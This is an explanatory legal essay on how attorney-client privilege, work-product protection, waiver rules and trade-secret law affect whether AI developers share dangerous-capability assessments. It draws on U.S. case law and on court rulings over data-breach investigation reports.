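# Legal privilege, trade secrets and litigation discovery as reasons to withhold AI safety findings

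## What the law protects, and what happens when a safety report is shared

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A safety finding is any result, report or internal assessment about what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A dangerous-capability assessment is a safety finding about whether a model could help cause severe harm. Developers publish some safety findings and decide who outside the company may read the rest. They have three legal reasons to be careful. Sharing a finding may forfeit the confidentiality of their dealings with lawyers, it may give away trade secrets, and the finding may later be used as evidence in a lawsuit against them.

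When a developer finishes a dangerous-capability assessment of a new model, an outside reviewer may ask to read it. An outside reviewer is a person or organisation that the developer does not employ and that wants non-public safety findings in order to judge them. Before the company's lawyers can say what the company would lose by sharing the assessment, they have to work out what legal protection it already has. People often skip this step, but it matters because a company cannot lose a protection that never covered the document.

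Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke write that the safest course is to give regulators and the public nothing from this testing, or to keep what is shared minimal and general. They also say that no court had ruled directly on privilege for AI red teaming when they wrote. Most claims about how the law treats AI safety findings are therefore inferred from cases on other subjects, including bribes, tax partnerships and Superman.

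### Attorney-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege keeps a confidential communication between a client and a lawyer out of court if its purpose was to get or give legal advice. Copying a lawyer on an email does not make the email privileged, and business advice is not privileged even when a lawyer gives it.

The leading case on how the privilege applies to companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, was paying foreign officials to win government business. The general counsel sent a questionnaire to the company's foreign managers, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and some 33 other officers and employees. Upjohn then told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about questionable payments, and the tax authorities demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. The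 Supreme Court rejected a lower court's test that confined the privilege to a "control group", the senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice. The people who know what happened in a company are often well below the top, and a lawyer who cannot hear from them in confidence cannot advise the company properly. The justices declined to set a general rule, but they found Upjohn's questionnaires privileged because employees were writing to counsel acting as counsel, on their superiors' orders and about their own duties, they knew the purpose was legal advice, and the company had kept their answers confidential.

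The government had argued that companies would consult lawyers anyway because they fear liability. The Court replied that without privilege, the depth and quality of their investigations would suffer. Anyone who wants privilege for AI safety testing can make the Court's argument.

The opinion also contains the limit that matters most for safety findings, which is that privilege covers what the client told the lawyer but not the underlying facts. The tax authorities could not read the questionnaires, but they could put the same questions to the same employees, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. Eichen and colleagues apply this to AI: a plaintiff's lawyer may ask employees under oath what a model did in testing, even if the employees learned it only from a privileged report. Litigants sometimes read this limit too broadly. In a Colorado case of September 2025, a former deputy sheriff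 relied on the *Upjohn* passage to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. McGuireWoods treats this as a misreading in *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025). Being allowed to ask witnesses what they saw does not entitle a litigant to the lawyer's record of interviewing them.

Company documents usually serve several purposes at once, so courts need a test to decide which are privileged. Most use a primary-purpose test, which Eichen and colleagues describe as weighing the legal and non-legal aims behind a communication to see which dominated. The federal appeals court in Washington uses a broader test. In a 2014 dispute over internal investigations at Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), a defence contractor, it held that legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes, and it vacated an order to disclose the files. The trial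 judge ordered disclosure again on other grounds, but the appeals court upheld the privilege a second time and cautioned that the judge's approach made the protection of internal investigations uncertain (Jones Day, *D.C. Circuit Prevents Disclosure of KBR's Internal Investigation Materials*, 2015). The federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices, left open in 2021 whether it would adopt the broader test.

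A dangerous-capability assessment that engineers write to help managers decide on a release would probably fail either test, because the engineers would have written it even if the company had no lawyers.

Which privilege law applies depends on the claim. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*, state law governs privilege in a civil case when state law supplies the rule of decision. This would usually include a suit by someone injured by an AI product, even in federal court. States have different privilege rules, and Illinois still uses the control-group test. In the European Union, the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010) that privilege does not protect a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations.

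### Work-product protection

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents and testimony. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, *Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, allows discovery of any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Under Rule 26(b)(3), however, a party ordinarily may not discover documents "prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial" by or for its opponent or the opponent's representative. The Supreme Court created this rule, known as work-product protection, in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) so that lawyers could prepare a case without the other side benefiting from their work.

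The author of work product need not be a lawyer, and the rule expressly mentions consultants, insurers and agents. But the protection is easier to overcome than privilege. The other side can get the material if it shows a substantial need and cannot obtain the equivalent by other means without undue hardship, although the judge must still protect a lawyer's mental impressions, opinions and legal theories from disclosure. Rule 26(b)(4)(D) separately covers an expert whom a party has hired for the case and does not plan to call as a witness. The other side may not question that expert about facts or opinions except in exceptional circumstances.

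Some plaintiffs seeking AI test results could have a stronger argument than most for the exception for need. In most disputes, a plaintiff can interview the same witnesses or inspect the same machine. But nobody outside the developer can rerun a test that was done with safeguards off on an internal version of a model that has since been deleted. This is an inference from the wording of the rule, not a court's holding.

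The federal appeals courts, called circuits, disagree about how closely a document must be tied to a lawsuit to be protected, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The D.C. Circuit described the split in *USA v. Deloitte LLP* (2010). Most circuits ask whether the document exists because of expected litigation. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has a stricter test that requires litigation to have been the primary motivating purpose. Under the majority's test, a document can also help with a business decision and keep its protection, provided that it would not have existed in substantially similar form without the prospect of litigation.

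Routine safety reports do not satisfy that proviso, because a developer that assesses every model before release would have produced much the same report with no lawsuit in prospect. The First Circuit reasoned similarly in 2009 about the tax workpapers of Textron, a manufacturer, when it concluded that their only purpose was to support a financial statement and its audit. Hiring the author through a law firm does not necessarily protect a report. A court ordered Capital One to produce a data-breach report that its lawyers had commissioned.

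### What disclosure does to each protection

Waiver is the loss of a protection, usually because its holder has shown the material to someone outside. Voluntarily disclosing privileged material to a third party generally destroys the privilege. In *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that privilege exists to make clients frank with their lawyers, and that a client willing to show the advice to others would probably have been frank without it. A confidentiality agreement does not normally prevent the waiver. Textron's case depended on work product because, as Faegre Drinker explains in *The D.C. Circuit Gets It Right in Deloitte*, a company that shows privileged material to its accountants waives the privilege. Loose circulation inside the company can also waive it, and Eichen and colleagues advise developers to limit privileged test reports to employees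 who need them for their work.

Work-product protection is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege because its purpose is to keep one side's preparation from the other side. Dow Chemical expected a dispute with the tax authorities over two partnerships. Its auditor, Deloitte, insisted on reading two of Dow's documents about them, including a tax opinion by outside counsel, before it would give the company's accounts a clean audit opinion. The government conceded that both documents were work product but argued that Dow had waived the protection by sharing them. The D.C. Circuit held that disclosure waives the protection only when the recipient is an adversary or a conduit to one, and that Deloitte was neither.

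The court decided that Deloitte was not an adversary because it could not be Dow's opponent in the sort of litigation that the documents dealt with, which concerned partnership taxes. The possibility that Deloitte might one day have a dispute with its client over something else did not change this. The judges contrasted a First Circuit case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lost its protection because it had given expense reports to the Defense Department's audit agency, the most likely adversary in any dispute over those expenses.

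To decide whether Deloitte was a conduit, the court asked whether Dow had shown the papers to some adversaries and not to others, and whether it had good reason to expect secrecy. In earlier cases, an agency's assurance of confidentiality "to the extent possible" had been too weak to justify that expectation, and so had a promise only to give notice before releasing anything. But Deloitte's professional code forbade it to disclose client information without consent. The code made an exception for valid subpoenas, which are formal demands for evidence, but the court did not think this defeated Dow's expectation of secrecy, since Deloitte could refuse to comply, as it had done, and leave Dow to come in and defend its papers.

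An evaluator that examines AI models for a developer is in something like Deloitte's position. AI evaluators have no long-standing professional code, however, so the promise of confidentiality has to come from the contract. They may also want the right to publish, or to alert a government to a serious danger. Deloitte could similarly issue an adverse opinion or report illegal acts, and the court saw nothing in those duties that would force it to reveal a lawyer's analysis. The court also worried that finding a waiver would discourage companies from being candid with auditors, who can all but compel disclosure by withholding a clean opinion. Few AI evaluators have that leverage, so this part of the reasoning applies less well to them. On balance, the comparison favours a developer whose contract keeps counsel's analysis secret while leaving the evaluator free to state its own conclusions.

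### Outsiders who count as insiders

Confidential communications can remain privileged even when some outsiders hear them. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit held that an accountant working for a tax lawyer, like an interpreter, could hear a client's confidences without ending the privilege if he was there to help the lawyer give legal advice. Eichen and colleagues expect the same reasoning to cover technical experts who test AI models. They advise having outside counsel hire and direct the testers and keep a record of relying on the testers' findings.

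The interpreter comparison fits testers poorly because a tester discovers things that neither the client nor the lawyer knew, while an interpreter passes on what the client already knows. The Second Circuit relied on this distinction in *United States v. Ackert* (1999), when it refused to extend *Kovel* to an investment banker whom a company's lawyer had asked for information the company did not have. *Kovel* is therefore less certain to protect a developer's original test results than help in reading them.

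Some courts go further and treat a contractor as the functional equivalent of an employee. In *In re Bieter* (1994), a federal appeals court did so for a consultant who worked closely on a client's property development and dealt with the client's lawyers. A safety contractor who works alongside an AI developer's staff every day might qualify. The argument is awkward for an outside reviewer, because the more the reviewer resembles an employee, the less valuable its review is as an outside review.

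According to the Ninth Circuit, the common-interest rule lets lawyers for different clients talk in pursuit of a common legal strategy if they have an agreement, which may be unwritten. A shared wish for the same outcome is not enough. Two developers defending the same kind of lawsuit could use the rule, but a developer and an evaluator who both hope that a model is safe probably could not, because they have no legal strategy in common.

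### Showing documents to the government

A company may have good reason to show a regulator everything but fear that private plaintiffs will then obtain it. Selective waiver is the idea that the company can share privileged material with the regulator and still withhold it from those plaintiffs. The idea comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Diversified Industries, Inc. v. Meredith* (1977), reheard by the full court in 1978. Diversified had given the SEC its law firm's report on an internal investigation. The full court let it keep the privilege against private litigants, reasoning that companies might otherwise stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate them.

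Several district courts also accepted selective waiver, but the other circuits did not. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit became the tenth to reject it, according to the list in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012).

The Ninth Circuit's case arose from a dispute over Superman. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, was managing claims for the heirs of the character's creators when a lawyer who had briefly worked for him copied the files and sent them to D.C. Comics, the heirs' opponent. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate and gave them the unredacted files in response to a subpoena he had requested himself. He had a letter promising that the government would not pass the files to outsiders "except as may be required by law or court order". D.C. Comics immediately requested everything he had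 given the prosecutors, and the courts ruled in its favor.

The judges thought experience had disproved the Eighth Circuit's fear, since companies had continued to hire investigators and cooperate with the government without selective waiver. They also thought selective waiver would encourage disclosure to agencies, whereas privilege exists to encourage disclosure to lawyers. Toberoff's letter did not help him either, because a promise made long after the legal advice could not have made anyone more candid when the advice was given. A dissenting judge in an earlier Sixth Circuit case had argued that cooperation with the government is another way to achieve compliance with the law. The Ninth Circuit accepted that this might be true but left the matter to Congress, which has created exceptions for a few regulators, including bank supervisors, and has declined to create a general one.

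Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 2008, limits how far a waiver of attorney-client privilege or work-product protection spreads. If a developer intentionally gives a federal agency one of twenty privileged memos, Rule 502(a) extends the waiver to the other nineteen only if they concern the same subject and "ought in fairness" to be considered together with it. The official note reserves this broader waiver for unusual cases in which a party puts protected material into litigation selectively and misleadingly. Bloomberg Law's *The Demise of Subject Matter Waiver* reports that courts generally confine the waiver to the disclosed documents when a party does not use them to its opponent's disadvantage.

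Eichen and colleagues warn that even a summary of test results can expose the full findings. The warning is sound for a company that plans to present the summary to a jury, but it looks overcautious for a plain report to a federal agency. Rule 502(a) does not cover disclosure to a private evaluator outside any proceeding, so a developer who shares findings that way depends on older case law that varies from court to court.

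Rule 502(d) offers stronger protection. A federal judge can order that a disclosure connected with the case before the court does not waive privilege or work-product protection, and the order then holds in every other federal and state proceeding. Without a pending case, a developer that wants to show an assessment to an evaluator before a release cannot get such an order, and a private agreement about the effect of disclosure binds only those who sign it. A company also cannot use a 502(d) order to obtain selective waiver indirectly. *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers*, from McGuireWoods, describes how that idea was rejected in the rule's legislative history.

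### Trade secrets and protective orders

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers business, scientific and technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

A confidentiality agreement is one of those measures. Companies routinely show trade secrets to suppliers, contractors and possible buyers. Trade secret protection ends when the owner tells someone who has no duty to keep the secret, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about the health and safety data that pesticide makers submit to the Environmental Protection Agency. A signed confidentiality agreement therefore normally preserves a trade secret, although it does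 little to preserve attorney-client privilege. The developer still takes a risk, because the recipient may be careless or break the agreement, and a lawsuit cannot make the information secret again.

It is less clear how much of a dangerous-capability assessment qualifies as a trade secret. The method for drawing hidden abilities out of a model, the test questions and the details of training all look like things a rival would pay for. The bare conclusion that a model gives substantial help with a cyberattack is harder to fit into the definition. Publishing it might embarrass the developer or alarm customers, but the statute protects information whose value comes from rivals not knowing it.

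In a lawsuit, trade secrecy mostly affects the terms on which the other side sees a document. The Supreme Court observed in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that there is no absolute privilege for trade secrets. Under Rule 26(c)(1)(G) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who finds good cause may issue a protective order requiring that a trade secret "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way". Such an order typically restricts a document to the opposing lawyers and named experts, who may use it only for that case and must file it under seal. The judge can forbid disclosure entirely, but the developer would have to show that no milder restriction is enough, which is hard when the finding is central to the claim.

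### What a safety finding can prove

A plaintiff who obtains a finding will mainly use it to show notice, meaning that the company knew of the danger. A manufacturer's duty to warn generally covers risks that it knew or should have known about, and an internal report dated before the injury is strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. The report can also increase the award, because many states allow punitive damages on top of compensation when a defendant consciously disregarded a known danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and the evidence that Ford knew of the danger included its own crash tests.

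The same documents can help the defence. Eichen and colleagues expect opponents to look above all for a company that tested a model and cannot show that it acted properly on the results. A report followed by a fix is evidence of care. Not testing is a weaker defence, because a plaintiff can argue that a competent developer would have run the test. Still, as these lawyers point out, proper red teaming leaves a long paper trail, and a company that sees the trail as a liability has a reason to write less down.

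### One assessment, two versions, five recipients

The table applies these rules to an invented example. Engineers write version A of a dangerous-capability assessment so that managers can decide whether to release a model. After someone threatens to sue over the model, the company's outside counsel hires a consultant to write version B, which is meant to help counsel prepare the defence. The company sends both versions to its outside counsel, one of its directors, a trustee of a separate trust that appoints some directors, an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator. The trustee is not a director herself. The entries are predictions based on the cases above, and "unsettled" marks points on which courts disagree or the precedents give no clear answer.

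| Recipient | Version A: privilege and work product | Version B: privilege | Version B: work product | Both versions: trade secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside counsel | None to lose. A letter asking for legal advice can be privileged; the attached report does not become so | Continues, if it existed. Unsettled whether *Kovel* covers original test results | Continues | Continues; lawyers owe a duty of confidence |
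| Director | None to lose | Continues, if the director needs the report for board business | Continues | Continues; directors owe a duty of confidence |
| Trustee who is not a director | None to lose | Unsettled. She is neither the client nor an employee, and would need the functional-equivalent or common-interest rule | Probably continues, if she has promised secrecy and is not a likely opponent | Continues under a duty of confidence |
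| Evaluator under a confidentiality agreement | None to lose | Probably ends, unless counsel engaged the evaluator to help give legal advice | Probably continues. Unsettled if the contract lets the evaluator publish or alert authorities | Continues |
| Regulator | None to lose | Ends in nearly every federal circuit, unless a statute provides otherwise | Probably ends if the regulator could bring a case on the same subject. Unsettled for a body without enforcement powers | Usually continues if law or agreement requires secrecy. Unsettled if the regulator may publish |

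Version A was probably never privileged or protected as work product, so the company waives nothing by sharing it. A plaintiff could demand it in discovery whether or not the evaluator has read it. A lawyer who objects that sharing it would waive protection is assuming that a release report written by engineers was legal advice or trial preparation, and a court would probably disagree.

A company has real grounds to guard version B, especially from a regulator who might sue. But this company has both versions, so it can give the evaluator version A, which contains the test results the evaluator needs, and keep the consultant's analysis for its lawyers. The difficulty arises when a company has only version B because it routed all of its testing through counsel.

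Sharing version A still carries some legal risk. An outside reviewer will write something back, and a plaintiff can ask for that too. If an independent expert warned in a letter that the safeguards do not work and the company released on schedule anyway, the letter would be stronger evidence of notice than anything in the engineers' own report. A cautious lawyer has reason to worry about what the company would do after receiving such a letter, but that risk is unrelated to privilege in version A.

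## Data-breach reports commissioned through lawyers

When hackers break into a company's computers, the company often calls a lawyer first. The lawyer hires a forensic investigator to work out how the hackers got in, hoping that the investigator's report will count as privileged or as work product if customers sue. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023).

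Data-breach reports commissioned through lawyers are the closest tested precedent for AI companies that route safety work through counsel. In both fields, the company's engineers need the document to do their jobs, and a plaintiff would want to read it. Judges have ruled on breach reports many times. The five rulings below all come from federal trial courts, so none binds other courts, but judges in the later cases compared their facts closely with those of the earlier cases.

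### Two reports that stayed private

After a 2013 data breach at the retailer Target, its outside counsel hired a Verizon team to investigate so that the lawyers could advise the company. According to Hogan Lovells' *Target Court Upholds Attorney-Client Privilege in Cyber Investigations*, a second Verizon team investigated the breach for several credit card brands, so that the brands and Target could learn how it happened. Target claimed no privilege for the second team's work. Lawyers call this arrangement a two-track investigation. Target also set up an internal task force, which the law firm Quarles says was meant to educate the company's lawyers about the breach.

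Financial institutions that had sued Target challenged 370 entries on its list of withheld documents. Hunton's *Federal Court Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine Upheld* recounts their argument that Target would have had to investigate anyway, to keep its customers and find its weak points. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota largely sided with Target in *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015). The plaintiffs were right that any retailer would have investigated, but Target had done so separately from its lawyers' investigation and had handed over the results. Lawsuits were also already pending when the lawyers' team compiled its report, which did not focus on repairs.

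Experian, a credit bureau, won a similar dispute in 2017, when a federal judge in California ruled that its breach report was protected. Mandiant, the cybersecurity firm that investigated the breach, had worked for Experian before, but the judge treated the earlier work as separate. It mattered more that Experian had kept the full report from the people responsible for responding to the breach. Mandiant gave the report to Experian's outside litigation counsel, who passed it to the in-house lawyers, and the company's incident response team received only a redacted version. The judge reasoned that the team would have received all of it if the report had been meant for repairs.

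The court also applied the work-product test used in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. This test favors defendants because a judge need not ask whether litigation was the primary or secondary motive for a document. An AI developer sued in that circuit would cite *Experian* first.

### Three reports that did not

Capital One, a bank, discovered in July 2019 that someone had stolen the personal data of about 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day, and within a week the two had signed an agreement with the cybersecurity firm Mandiant to work at the lawyers' direction. But Capital One had retained Mandiant since November 2015 to help in case of a breach, according to Hutnik's *District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report* (2020), and had signed a work order with it as recently as January 2019. Byte Back's *Breach Report in Capital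 One Litigation Not Privileged* (2020) says the new agreement covered incident response, digital forensics, malware analysis and remediation. The court found these services virtually identical to those in the old contract.

The way Capital One paid Mandiant also counted against the bank. It had first paid from its cybersecurity budget, as a "business critical" expense, and moved the cost to the legal department only after the breach. Mandiant delivered its report to Debevoise, which shared it with the bank's legal department, its board and dozens of technical employees. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) notes that external auditors and regulators also received copies.

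In May 2020, a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's forensic report on its data breach, and a district judge affirmed the order a month later. The magistrate accepted that litigation was likely when Mandiant did the work. As ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action* explains, he concluded that Mandiant would have written the report in the same form even if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The district judge suggested that companies wanting protection should use different vendors, scopes of work or investigation teams.

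Hackers attacked the law firm Clark Hill in September 2017, and a former client, Guo Wengui, sued after his confidential information became public. Clark Hill's outside counsel had hired the consultants Duff & Phelps, and the firm claimed that its usual security vendor, eSentire, had run a separate investigation for business purposes. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the Duff & Phelps report privately and rejected this account.

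He found no sign that eSentire had produced any findings. Its documented work stopped two days after the attack began, on the day Duff & Phelps arrived. Clark Hill had also undermined its own case by implying that it had done no real business investigation. When Guo's lawyers asked in writing why the attack had succeeded, the firm refused to answer, on the ground that everything it understood about the attack came from outside counsel and their consultants.

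Clark Hill had given the report to some of its leaders and technical staff and to the FBI, and the report contained pages of advice on tightening security. Boasberg concluded that the firm had wanted Duff & Phelps's expertise in cybersecurity rather than legal advice from its lawyers. That defeated its claims to both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. He distinguished the *Target* ruling on its facts without deciding whether it was correct. His reasoning did not rely on who paid Duff & Phelps.

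Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, received two security alerts on May 29, 2019. It hired the law firm BakerHostetler that day to advise on whether it had to notify anyone, and the lawyers hired Kroll, an investigations firm, the next day. Under the contract, Kroll was to find out whether an intruder had compromised sensitive data, and how much, and to work with the company's technical staff to fix weaknesses. Rutter's paid Kroll directly and received its report, and there was no evidence that the lawyers saw the report first.

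Magistrate Judge Karoline Mehalchick of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ordered Rutter's to produce Kroll's report in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021). The most damaging evidence came from the company's vice president of technology, who had signed the Kroll contract. He testified that he had not been contemplating lawsuits, that he knew of nobody at Rutter's who was, and that Kroll would have done the work anyway. He also signed a declaration that the report would have looked substantially different without the threat of litigation or the duty to notify people. Mehalchick gave the declaration no weight because a duty to notify is not litigation.

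She also relied on the contract. She reasoned that a company that does not yet know whether a breach has happened cannot believe that a lawsuit will follow. This reasoning goes rather far, since an investigator's first task is to find out whether something went wrong. Applied strictly, it would deny work-product protection to nearly every investigation that starts early.

### What separated the winners from the losers

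Lawyers stood between the company and the investigator on paper in all five cases, so that alone cannot explain the results.

| Case | Investigator's role in the business | Who received the report | What weighed most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | A separate team from the same firm worked for the card brands | Mainly lawyers; no sign of wide non-legal use | A second, unprivileged investigation met the business need | Protected |
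| Experian (2017) | Earlier work, which the judge treated as separate | Outside and in-house counsel; a redacted version to the response team | The response team never got the full report | Protected |
| Capital One (2020) | On retainer since 2015 for the same services | Lawyers, board, dozens of technical staff, auditors, regulators | The bank would have needed the same report anyway | Not protected |
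| Clark Hill (2021) | Took over from the usual vendor during the attack | Lawyers, leaders, technical staff, the FBI | It was the only real investigation | Not protected |
| Rutter's (2021) | Worked with technical staff on fixes | The company directly | An executive's testimony and the wording of the contract | Not protected |

Work-product protection depended mainly on whether the company would have commissioned much the same report without any prospect of a lawsuit. A company with only one report will usually struggle to deny this, because it must learn how the intruders got in whether or not anyone sues. It can deny it if a second report serves that purpose. For attorney-client privilege, Boasberg asked whether the company was really seeking the lawyer's advice or the technician's.

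Courts treated circulation mainly as evidence on these questions. The lenient waiver rule for work product does not help if wide sharing persuades a judge that the document was never work product. Boasberg did not need to decide whether sharing with the FBI had waived any protection. A lawyer therefore has a sound reason to tell an AI developer to keep a counsel-commissioned report within a small group, even when the recipients are friendly.

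Written recommendations can also weaken a company's claim to protection, because advice on repairs suggests a business purpose. Courts disagree on this. In a case about a breach at the hotel chain Marriott, a judge protected a report that included recommendations, because the lawyers had hired IBM to solve a precise and limited problem about regulators and expected litigation. Schwarcz and colleagues list eight factors that judges have weighed, including whether the company boasted publicly about its investigator. They describe the law as unpredictable even for sophisticated lawyers. Most companies still fail to protect their reports. In 2021, McGuireWoods' *Another Company Loses a Data Breach Investigation Work Product Claim* counted only a handful of successes.

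### Interviews with breach lawyers and investigators

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how these rules affect breach investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. They approached all ten law firms that an earlier study had found on more than two insurers' lists of approved lawyers, then added large firms with cybersecurity practices and people whom interviewees recommended. They reached lawyers at 70% of the law firms with ties to more than two major cyberinsurers, and investigators at 65% of the comparable cybersecurity firms.

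Recording made people uncomfortable, so one researcher took notes while another asked questions. The researchers later sent everyone they had interviewed a summary of their findings and made minor corrections. They also coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to record everything the client had done wrong. Many lawyers blamed the recent rulings. One said that about three quarters of their cases had produced a written report before *Capital One*, and that at most a quarter did now.

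The worst findings were the least likely to be written down. Several lawyers said they would avoid a written report when the client's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, while a company with strong defences was more likely to get one. When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it. One banned adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable.

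Some lawyers were especially keen to keep recommendations out of writing. One explained that if an investigator lists nine improvements and the client makes three, the other six become evidence after the next breach. The lawyers generally thought that spoken advice or a memo written by the lawyers was enough. Investigators disagreed, because spoken advice can be lost when employees leave and is impractical for details such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. Written recommendations also help security teams ask their managers for money. Investigators compared advice relayed through lawyers to a game of telephone, because the message changes along the way.

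Lawyers also controlled who could talk to whom. Most limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers at the client, so the employees who knew the company's systems best often had to leave a call once they had answered the investigators' questions. At the strictest firms a lawyer had to be on every call and email, though most lawyers exempted logistics. One investigator warned that evidence could disappear while a request went through counsel. Some lawyers preferred an investigator who had never worked with the client, because *Capital One* had made previous ties a risk to privilege. But a new investigator has to learn the network while an attack may still be under way.

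Insurers, regulators and other third parties routinely had trouble getting information about a breach, more so than people inside the company, even though a cyberinsurer often pays a large share of the response costs. Most lawyers said they limited what they shared because they feared waiving privilege. They also feared leaks, refusals of insurance cover and new regulatory investigations, which are unrelated to privilege.

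Yet no court had squarely decided whether showing a breach report to a cyberinsurer waives privilege. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that insurers may accept lawyers' warnings that it might, so nobody brings a case that would settle the question. An untested legal risk can therefore keep documents from outsiders for years, and an AI developer's outside reviewer could easily be denied documents for the same reason.

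### How far the interviews can be trusted

Interviews are useful for learning how a practice works and what reasons people give for it, but Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. The figures above describe only the people who answered, and one lawyer's estimate about their own caseload applies only to that caseload.

The lawyers' admissions are the most convincing evidence, because lawyers gain nothing by telling researchers that they discourage written reports. The investigators' complaints need more caution, because investigators compete with lawyers for control of the response, and a list of recommendations can bring them more work. The researchers also left out companies' general counsel, who might have known whether clients carried out the advice they heard by phone. Nobody measured whether companies without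 written reports suffered more breaches afterwards. It is reasonable to conclude from the interviews that these practices make computer systems less secure, but the study does not demonstrate it.

In Baker's (2022) summary on *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, the thesis is that breach lawyers have lost perspective in their pursuit of privilege. That is harsher than the evidence supports, because many of the lawyers were reacting to court decisions that had exposed their clients.

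### What the lawyers say in their defence

The lawyers' first argument for this practice is that it protects candour. In the first days of a breach, investigators make guesses, and many are wrong. One lawyer described a chief executive who immediately decided that the attackers had come in through the technology director's computer, but timestamps showed that the break-in had started earlier. If written down, such a guess would look like a finding to a jury. The same lawyer had seen a preliminary report accuse the client of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", which is more a judgement of the company's character than a technical result. Some recommendations are sales material that investigators copy from one client's report to the next.

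Lawyers who defend breached companies deny that investigating a breach is ordinary business. Meal, Visser and Cohen (2021) stress in *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Doc Ruling* that companies have compelling legal reasons to investigate and contain a breach. A company has to know what the intruders took before its lawyers can say whom it must notify.

The study supports part of this defence. If lawyers stopped commissioning reports after *Capital One*, then the loss of protection stopped findings from being written down, and firmer protection might lead lawyers to put some of them in writing again. One lawyer told the researchers that the trend in the courts was doing cybersecurity a disservice.

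But candour justifies only some of what the interviewees described. It is a reason to delay writing until the facts are clear, or to cut an investigator's speculation, but not to leave a company without a final record of its worst failures or to let its own security staff hear the results second-hand. Privilege is supposed to help clients learn the truth from their advisers, yet clients sometimes learned less so that their claim to privilege would look stronger.

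The courts share responsibility for that, because judges who treat repair advice and wide circulation as signs of a business purpose reward companies for producing less useful reports. The two-track method avoids this problem in theory, since the business track can be as frank and widely read as the company wants, but the vast majority of the lawyers interviewed said that two-track investigations were not common. Target had one because the payment card brands required an independent investigation.

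Schwarcz and colleagues propose a separate confidentiality protection for material produced while responding to a breach, whether or not a lawyer commissioned it. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Plaintiffs could still learn what had happened, and investigators could write freely to the client's engineers. The proposal depends on lawmakers choosing well what companies must disclose, because too short a list would let companies keep their findings secret and avoid accountability.

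### From breaches to model tests

Developers run most capability tests before they release a model, so these tests are closer to the security testing that companies do before any breach than to breach reports, which follow an event that invites lawsuits. The law gives such security testing less protection. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that work-product protection is almost never available for it, because a company cannot reasonably expect litigation over defences that have not yet failed.

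Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer, tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014 after a breach in 2015. A federal court in Oregon held that the audits were normal business functions and that putting lawyers in charge of them did not make them privileged. A dangerous-capability assessment that a developer carries out before every release is much more like Premera's audits than Target's investigation. The reasoning in *Rutter's* also fits well, since the purpose of such an assessment is to find out whether there is a problem.

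A developer already facing lawsuits over earlier models could argue that it had good reason to expect more, and a judge might agree that litigation was foreseeable. But Capital One lost because it could not show that its report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation. Expecting lawsuits would not help the developer show this, because it would have needed the test results anyway to decide whether to release the model.

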